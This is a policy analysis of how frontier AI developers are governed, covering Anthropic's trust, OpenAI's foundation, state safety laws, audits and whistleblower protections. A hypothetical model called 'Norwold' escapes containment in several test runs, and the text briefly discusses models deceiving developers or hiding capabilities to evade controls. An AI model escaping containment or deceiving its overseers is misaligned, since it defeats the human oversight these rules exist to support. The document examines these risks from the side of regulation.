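Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, through a special share called Class T. In 2023 it could elect one of five, with the number due to rise to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which the trust's lawyers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust is meant to have five trustees, with knowledge of fields such as AI safety and national security.

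The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and can act only through the directors they elect. To stop a release that Dario Amodei favoured, they would have to persuade their four directors to vote against it. If the four refused, the trustees could replace them and have the new directors vote. Replacing directors could work against a policy the company pursued for a year, but it would be a slow way to stop a release due within days.

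Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders' 50.1% of the vote is enough to choose them. A company called Founder LLC holds the founders' special share, and each of the seven founders has one vote in the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, so any four founders can outvote all the public investors, and Amodei too. Anthropic warned in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance.

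Anthropic's investors could end the trust, at least before the listing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that a supermajority of them could abolish it and remove its directors. The listing changed how votes are distributed, and Anthropic created Class E shares for employees, which vote only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the final say has moved from outside investors towards people who work at the company. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and expects it to gain real control only after enough founders have left.

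Once most founders have left and their share lapses, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. An outsider who bought up the voting stock would then need two annual elections to replace most of the directors shareholders elect. The same delay that protects the mission from a hostile buyer also makes poor directors harder to remove.

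The two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has plenty of experience with products that can kill people and with trials that must finish before a drug can be sold. But neither man made his career in AI research, so they would have to rely on the company's own researchers to explain why a test result was alarming.

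Nasdaq requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to let independent directors oversee board nominations and executive pay. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, but uses the exemption only in part. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees, Financial Express reports. But Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, KSL notes. She therefore helps to find the directors who will supervise her and other executives, although the trust still has the deciding vote on four of the directors. The exemption makes sense for a controlling owner that can protect its own interests, but it is harder to justify for a trust that has no economic stake and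 exists to protect the public.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. Their authority came from charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). No attorney general has the same standing over Anthropic, which no charity controls. The terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025 are therefore the best available evidence of what officials demand of a frontier developer's board when they have bargaining power. The officials had that power largely because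 OpenAI was founded as a charity.

The fullest text on board structure is the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Under it, the OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue shares that vote on directors. A majority of the company's directors must be independent of management. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.

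The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' returns "or any other interest". This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance these interests. Campaigners who had fought the restructuring singled out this term in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They still thought the outcome was contrary to the charity's mission, but called it a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

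The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

None of these terms determines what the committee or the directors decide. If Norwold were under the same terms, its committee could impose the eight-week delay, but nothing would oblige it to, whether the model escaped in three runs or in thirty. The directors could not give the share sale in four weeks as their reason for voting for release, but they could argue that a less careful rival is about to launch a similar model and that humanity is better off if customers use Norwold's. That argument fits OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director whose real concern was the share price could make the same argument, and the minutes would not show the difference.

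The agreement also leaves gaps in who decides. It doesn't define a safety issue, so somebody must classify a decision as one before the ban on considering money applies. The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives whatever safety information the board receives, but he learns of a problem this way only if managers tell the board. He might learn more through the committee's general power to review safety practices. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent. The foundation keeps its power over appointments only while it holds a particular class of shares, which the foundation's board may choose to give up.

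The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a move of the headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense, and can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. These terms let officials watch the structure closely but give them no vote on decisions about a model.

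| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects most of the company's directors | a trust, four of seven | the foundation, all of them |
| Who elects the rest | shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by the founders | nobody |
| What directors weigh on safety issues | returns, people affected and the stated purpose | the mission alone |
| Who can stop a release | the board | the board and the foundation's safety committee |
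| Who can enforce the arrangement from outside | mainly shareholders | attorneys general as well |

OpenAI has the stricter arrangement on paper, but its weakness is that the two boards overlap, and the terms barely change that. They require only that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. The foundation did once try to impose its values on the business, but another critic, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed them (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

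### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal right to do this. They owed no duty to increase investors' profits, shareholders could not vote them out, and no court intervened.

Altman was back within days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. Venture capitalists also pressed for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

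The directors' motives remain in dispute, so this may not be a case of a safety board losing to money. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI's next board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concern about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in haste, without a full inquiry, and without expecting to destabilise the company. The new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so the review doesn't settle what the directors' motives were. The old board might have stayed in place if it had prepared its case and explained it to staff.

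Whatever the motive, the episode shows that the directors' power depended on the staff. They could replace the chief executive but couldn't make several hundred engineers work for his successor, and without the engineers there was little company left to control. A walkout would have hurt Anthropic's trustees just as badly, although TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel told investors at the time that the same thing could not happen there. The trustees were less likely to try to remove a chief executive, since investors could abolish the trust.

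Fried sees that threat of abolition as an advantage, because guardians of a mission who know that investors can remove them will push less hard and last longer. With Idan Reiter he compared OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which he counts as the only other business to give such guardians power over its investors. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted independent directors who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors decided to end the company's licence in Israel, over Unilever's objections. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also got the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most worried about safety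 left.

Three companies are weak evidence for a theory, and nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted. Fried's argument also has a drawback that matters more for an AI developer than for an ice cream company. A trust that backs down whenever investors feel strongly will back down over the releases worth the most money, and these may be the most dangerous ones.

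The crisis suggests that a power to delay a model's release is more useful than a power to dismiss the chief executive. Employees who would resign if their chief executive were fired might accept an eight-week delay. A safety committee that can hold back a single model could use that power several times a year without destroying the company.

### Whether independent boards take fewer risks

Banks offer the best evidence on whether board structure restrains risk, because many failed in 2007 and 2008 and researchers could compare their boards. Banks also resemble AI developers in that shareholders keep the gains from risky decisions while outsiders bear part of the losses.

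The evidence on board independence is discouraging. In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. This was partly because those boards prudently raised more capital, which protected lenders at shareholders' expense, so the finding doesn't prove that independent directors had been reckless. Beltratti and Stulz (2012) compared large banks around the world and also found that those with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse.

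Financial expertise on the board didn't help either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and supported taking them, which may even have been sensible for shareholders at the time.

Two studies found that banks with stronger internal risk management did better in the financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored about 70 large US banks on measures such as whether they had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the risk committee met. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a smaller risk of extreme losses during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief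 risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had better returns in the crisis, while the usual measures of good governance were either unrelated to returns or associated with lower ones.

These studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements. A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer because it is cautious, in which case forcing a reckless bank to hire one would change little. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and US regulators required those above $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2019) tested the effect of these requirements by comparing banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk. Banks were under many other new rules at the time, which makes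 a modest effect hard to detect, but this study bears more directly on whether to legislate than the more hopeful ones do.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used a similar method to study companies in general, after new rules had forced some of them to add outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they couldn't. The study measured profit and share value, so its findings apply to safety only by analogy, though a frontier developer is probably among the hardest companies for an outsider to understand.

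The bank studies raise the question of whom an independent director is independent from. Stock exchange rules define it as independence from management. A director who is free of the managers and loyal to shareholders may want more risk than the managers do, because managers can lose their jobs and reputations, while shareholders also own shares in other companies. A law that required Norwold to appoint more independent directors without changing their duty to shareholders could make a hasty release more likely. OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts targets the right problem, though nobody can check what a director has in mind.

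### What a law can require

An inspector can verify most features of a board. A law could require a frontier developer to have a safety committee, as signatories of the White House Accord are already asked to do. It could bar members from owning shares in the developer or its suppliers, require some of them to know the field, and let the committee hire its own experts and delay a release. It could also require the head of safety to report to the committee, which would decide that person's pay and dismissal. This reporting line is the best supported of these measures, though the evidence is only a correlation among banks. With it, Norwold's committee would learn of the three runs directly from the people who had seen them, before the head of product could describe them as unrealistic.

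No statute can make a director willing to say no to a successful chief executive in front of colleagues, with $10 billion of sales at stake. Enron's board failed even though most of its members were outsiders and an accounting professor chaired its audit committee. California's agreement requires directors who serve on both of OpenAI's boards to take a yearly course on their duty to the mission. Legislation can hardly do more to influence how directors think, and the company's own compliance officer helps teach the course.

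The law can make it less risky for directors to refuse the chief executive by preventing the chief executive from removing them, and by giving them fixed terms and fees that don't depend on the share price. But these protections also cover a director who is stubborn or wrong, as Unilever would say it found. Independence and expertise requirements also conflict, as they do for safety staff who own shares. A strict independence rule would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, while a loose one would let Norwold fill the committee with the chief executive's former colleagues.

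## Laws that govern how safety decisions are made

A statute can control what happens before Norwold's directors vote, though it can't give them the courage to refuse their chief executive. It can require the company to look for certain dangers, write down in advance how it will respond to them, follow that plan and report what goes wrong. The company still chooses the tests and the response.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) analysed laws of this kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for and manage a risk but lets it choose the measures. More traditional rules prescribe either a technology or a result. For hamburgers, a technology rule would set the cooking temperature, and a results rule would limit the bacteria in the cooked meat. A management-based rule requires the producer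 to work out where its food could become contaminated and write a plan to control those points, as US meat and poultry plants have had to do since the late 1990s.

A technology rule might require Norwold to run every containment test on computers with no physical link to the internet. A rule about results might forbid release if the model escapes in more than one test run in 10,000. A management-based rule would make Norwold decide how to test containment and what escape rate to accept, put both in writing, and keep to them.

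A technology rule works well when one method suits every firm, and a rule about results works well when officials can measure them. If firms differ and nobody can measure results reliably, planning may be the only thing left to regulate. Frontier developers fit that description because they change their methods often and experts dispute the tests for danger. Firms also know their own operations, so they may find cheaper ways to reduce a risk than an official would. Coglianese and Starobin (2020) discuss this advantage in a book chapter also called *Management-Based Regulation*.

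However, Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management-based regulation entangles officials with firms far more than other kinds of rule do, partly because it is unclear what counts as "good management". An inspector can easily see that Norwold has a plan, but to judge whether the plan is good, she needs much of the knowledge that regulators lacked when they chose this kind of rule.

### Evidence from toxic chemicals

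*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) is the best-known test of the approach. Fourteen US states had passed laws that made manufacturing plants review how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce them. In Massachusetts, a plant had to write the plan but didn't have to carry it out. Bennear followed about 31,000 plants and compared the change in releases at those subject to such laws with the change at those that were not. Releases fell by roughly 30% more at the plants with planning duties, which were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste. The difference lasted for about six years after a state passed its law, by which time the plants may have already made the easy improvements.

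The data came from the factories, which had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it. Bennear estimated in a later paper that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below the threshold and were no longer counted. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also examines pollution prevention plans, cautions that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports.

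The study is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do even when the law doesn't dictate the plan. But a compulsory review could turn up measures that saved a factory money, because a factory that wastes less solvent also buys less. The effect is probably weaker where safety costs the firm money, as an eight-week delay at Norwold would.

### California: the developer's own framework becomes binding

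California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

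The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights, and the risks of using a model in-house. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so a developer could satisfy the item on outside testers by explaining that it seldom uses them. No official approves the framework or decides whether its thresholds are sensible.

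The developer sets the safety standard, and the law makes that standard binding. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Violations include a developer's failure to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each one, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers death or bodily injury caused by theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke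 such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

Norwold's three escapes would not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the test was designed to see whether the model would get out. Norwold would have to report it if the model later escaped from a customer's network and injured patients by disabling a hospital's equipment, but probably not if the hospital lost only a week of billing records. Officials will therefore hear about most disasters but few near misses, which are far more common and would show where the next disaster might come from.

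### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final Act dropped that ban and follows California in leaving the safety standard to the developer.

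The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and lets a state office make rules, Davis Polk notes. The rulemaking provision, quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, mentions "additional reporting or publication requirements". That wording would let the office make developers publish more, but it doesn't clearly let it decide how safe a model must be.

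Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, and again the developer chooses the content. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main difference. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside party to check its compliance with the Act each year. Advocates had also sought an audit requirement in California and New York, but neither final law included one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

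### The EU Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

The chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may go ahead with a model only if the model's risk meets them. It must normally let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other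 harms.

Up to this point the developer sets the standard, as in the American states. But the signatory must send its framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the AI Office thinks the criteria are too lax, it can ask whether the provider has met the Act's own duty to reduce systemic risk. SB 53 contains no such duty, so California's Attorney General could not use it against a developer for following a bad framework. Norwold might have to explain to the AI Office why it accepted three escapes in a hundred runs, while in California it would only have to publish them.

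### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump described it as morally binding. Each company decides what its controls should achieve, and an auditor can't trigger a penalty by finding that they have failed.

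| | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Who checks from outside | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | the developer | the Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | the developer | the Attorney General and a state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | the developer | an auditor the developer hires, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
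| EU AI Act and Code | the developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | the AI Office and outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | the company | an outside auditor | none |

### What an audit can test

An audit of a safety decision can check whether the developer's statements are true (accuracy), whether it followed its framework (compliance), or whether the framework is good enough (adequacy).

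Suppose Norwold's framework permits release if a model escapes in fewer than 5% of containment runs and two named executives have reviewed the result. An auditor checking accuracy would compare the published escape rate of 3% with the test logs. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that 3% is below the limit and that both executives saw the result before the release. Neither auditor would need to judge whether the model is safe.

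In an adequacy audit, the auditor would judge whether 5% is a sensible limit and whether a hundred runs are enough. Three escapes in a hundred runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the model might well exceed the limit it appeared to meet. An expert might also object that the test network was easier or harder to escape from than a customer's would be. If the law made Norwold accept the auditor's judgments, the auditor would be making the safety decision, which accuracy and compliance audits leave to the developer.

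The Illinois audit covers accuracy and compliance. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough power to do their jobs. None of these duties requires the auditor to judge whether the framework's limits are low enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work as intended, but a process can work as intended and still permit a dangerous release.

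How well an auditor can separate compliance from adequacy depends on how precisely the developer writes its framework. The auditor can check compliance with a limit of 5%. If Norwold's framework instead promised "sufficient" containment, the auditor would have to make its own safety judgement about what is sufficient or accept Norwold's. If it accepted Norwold's, the audit would test very little.

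### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see the unredacted versions of published documents, and its report must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different firm next year, so even an auditor with a fixed fee has a reason to please the developer if it wants the work again.

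*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem in Gujarat, an Indian state that requires many polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their emissions. About half of the 473 factories in the experiment went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

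Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, or airborne dust and soot. The engineers found that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as if the auditors had chosen them to suit the client. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less.

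The experiment combined random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements and later a bonus for accuracy, so it can't show how much each contributed. Frontier developers are also harder to audit than chimney emissions. In Gujarat, an engineer could catch a false reading by measuring again with a second instrument, and the law set a number to compare the reading with. A second team could likewise use the same records to repeat an audit of whether Norwold's executives had reviewed a test result. But two teams might honestly disagree about whether the test was adequate, and a regulator could not tell from the disagreement whether either had been trying to please the client.

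Illinois could still adopt much of the Gujarat arrangement. From January 2027 the state will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. It could charge similar fees for audits, pay auditors from a common fund, and assign them itself. This would be difficult in practice because few firms understand frontier models and have no ties to the developers. With only two or three qualified firms, random assignment would achieve little, although central payment might still help.

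California has addressed the problem by regulating the auditors. Its AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a developer's controls satisfy state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid interests that would be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. Under the final rule, an auditor who hopes to work at Norwold can give it a favorable audit and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

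### SB 813 and voluntary assessment

Another California bill on outside assessment, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026, though sources disagree about this. The official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that Governor Newsom signed it that day and that it is Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms the signing and gives 1 January as the date it takes effect.

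Much of the confusion comes from outdated accounts. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* described the bill after legislators approved it on 30 August, when it still needed the governor's signature. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the text, also describes the bill as a proposed law and refers to a new state commission. The final text creates no commission and gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

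By 2028 the agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks, and each applicant proposes the measures and methods it would use. Such an organisation could therefore examine whether Norwold's model is dangerous, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. But SB 813 expressly states that developers don't have to hire one. A developer that hires one may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

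The law gives developers a modest reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court can consider that an auditor examined it under a recognised standard, though this doesn't decide the case. An organisation that approved models easily might attract more clients, so much will depend on how readily the agency suspends organisations for poor work. Norwold would keep the final decision even after a bad assessment.

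### When the law makes promises costly

A law that binds a company to its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. Norwold could promise never to release a model that has escaped in a containment test, or promise only to consider the test results before release. After the three escapes, Norwold would be penalized for releasing the model if it had made the first promise, but not if it had made the second.

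A $1 million fine is too small to have much influence on how a developer words its framework. But a breach could also support a lawsuit against directors for knowingly letting the company break the law, and it would embarrass a company about to sell shares. These risks could encourage a developer to promise less. However, it has to publish its framework, and customers, staff or journalists may notice if it promises much less than its rivals' frameworks do.

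Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing the development of more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It said that tests could not yet show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Some safeguards in the old policy, such as protection against the most capable state-backed hackers, might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports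 on the risks of its models.

These are serious reasons, though they also suit a company that wants to keep training models. The argument about competitors could justify almost any release while the race is close. However, Anthropic delayed training in November 2026, nine months after giving up the pledge, so a company that weakens a promise does not always act less cautiously.

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic changed its policy, but the timing is poor evidence that the law caused the change. Anthropic did not list fear of penalties among its reasons. In December 2025, it had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and able to go beyond the law. On that view, the pledge to pause had never been legally binding in California. A court might disagree, because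 SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which could also describe the voluntary policy.

If developers can keep two documents, the law does less to discourage ambitious promises but also less to enforce them, since the public may read the ambitious document while the Attorney General enforces the modest one.

A legislature could limit the problem without writing the whole framework itself. It could, for example, require every framework to state a measurable limit for each danger and what the company will do when a model exceeds it. It could also provide that a weaker version takes effect only 60 days after publication and never applies to a model the company has already finished training. Norwold could then no longer weaken its framework just before releasing a model. An inspector could enforce this rule by checking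 only the dates, and Norwold would still choose its own limits. However, a waiting period would slow down a developer that wanted to replace a useless test with a better one, unless the law exempted changes that plainly made the framework stricter.

### Compliance on paper

A company can also have a strong plan and not follow it, or have a plan that nobody expects to use. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP had met its duty to file a plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, and federal officials had approved it. The plan listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the animals to protect, and named as an expert a scientist who had died several years earlier.

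The first public test of whether a frontier developer had followed its own safety framework came in February 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's safety framework and therefore SB 53. It argued that the framework required extra safeguards at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The safeguards in question would protect against a model acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving people or hiding what it can do.

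OpenAI denied this, Fortune reported. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task for a long time without help. OpenAI said it had found no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project and other critics found the wording clear. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

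The allegation is unproven. To resolve it, a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, as judges routinely do with contracts. It might then have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. If OpenAI's honest opinion settles that question, a developer can avoid a safeguard by judging that the condition for it hasn't arisen. Otherwise, a judge or jury must assess a frontier model's capabilities, which a management-based law was meant to leave to the developer.

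An audit like the one in Illinois could narrow such a dispute by establishing, before the release or within a year of it, which tests OpenAI had run, who had interpreted the framework, and whether anyone inside the company had disagreed. A legislature could also borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts tend to read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI would then have lost the argument over its wording. Such a rule would encourage developers to write clearly, but also to write as little as possible.

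### What staff may report, and to whom

Auditors mostly see what a company has recorded. If Norwold's executives signed the form without reading the test result, the staff who wrote it up are the most likely to know. SB 53 therefore protects whistleblowers, but its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Norwold's head of safety qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to find the same problem probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if she reports a breach of SB 53.

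SB 53 lets the staff it covers report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has followed every rule. This matters because a developer can comply fully with its own framework and still make a dangerous decision. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil defendants usually face, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

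Under SB 53, a protected report may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate, but not to the public or the press. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 posted their complaints publicly, so any protection under the law would depend on what they had reported before their dismissal, and to whom. EU law is broader. It also covers contractors, and it can protect someone who goes public after officials fail to act or when the danger is imminent. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

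Illinois largely copied California's protections. Cooley notes that New York removed its protections from the RAISE Act, including those for contractors and subcontractors. That leaves employees there with the state's general labour law.

Large developers in California must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Norwold plans to sell shares in four weeks, so a report through this channel might reach the board two months after the release. The head of safety could instead describe the three escapes directly to the Attorney General, who could sue for a penalty if Norwold had broken its framework. If Norwold had followed a lax framework and told the truth about it, SB 53 would protect her job but give the Attorney General no power to delay the model.

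## Release, training and pause decisions: what is left to the developer

Suppose Norwold has complied with every law on process. It has written a framework, run its tests and shown the directors the results. Someone at the company still has to decide what to do with a model that escaped in three runs out of a hundred. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that hundreds of earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, may have already made release inevitable.

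### The decisions and the knowledge they need

| Decision | Knowledge it needs | Who has most of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which capabilities count as dangerous | how attackers work, and what a pathogen or a power cut can do | security agencies and specialists in each field |
| What evidence is enough | how the test works, and how well it predicts real use | the developer's testers, and outside evaluators with the same access |
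| Whether to train further | what the model will be able to do after more training | the developer, but only as a forecast |
| Whether to use the model internally | what it can reach inside the company, and who monitors it | the developer |
| Whether to release it | what it can do, what users will try, and what rival models already allow | the developer, security agencies and customers each have part |
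| Which users or uses to restrict | where the model fails, and what the user's work requires | the developer and the customer |
| Whether to withdraw it | signs of misuse, and the cost to people who rely on the model | the developer, victims and customers |

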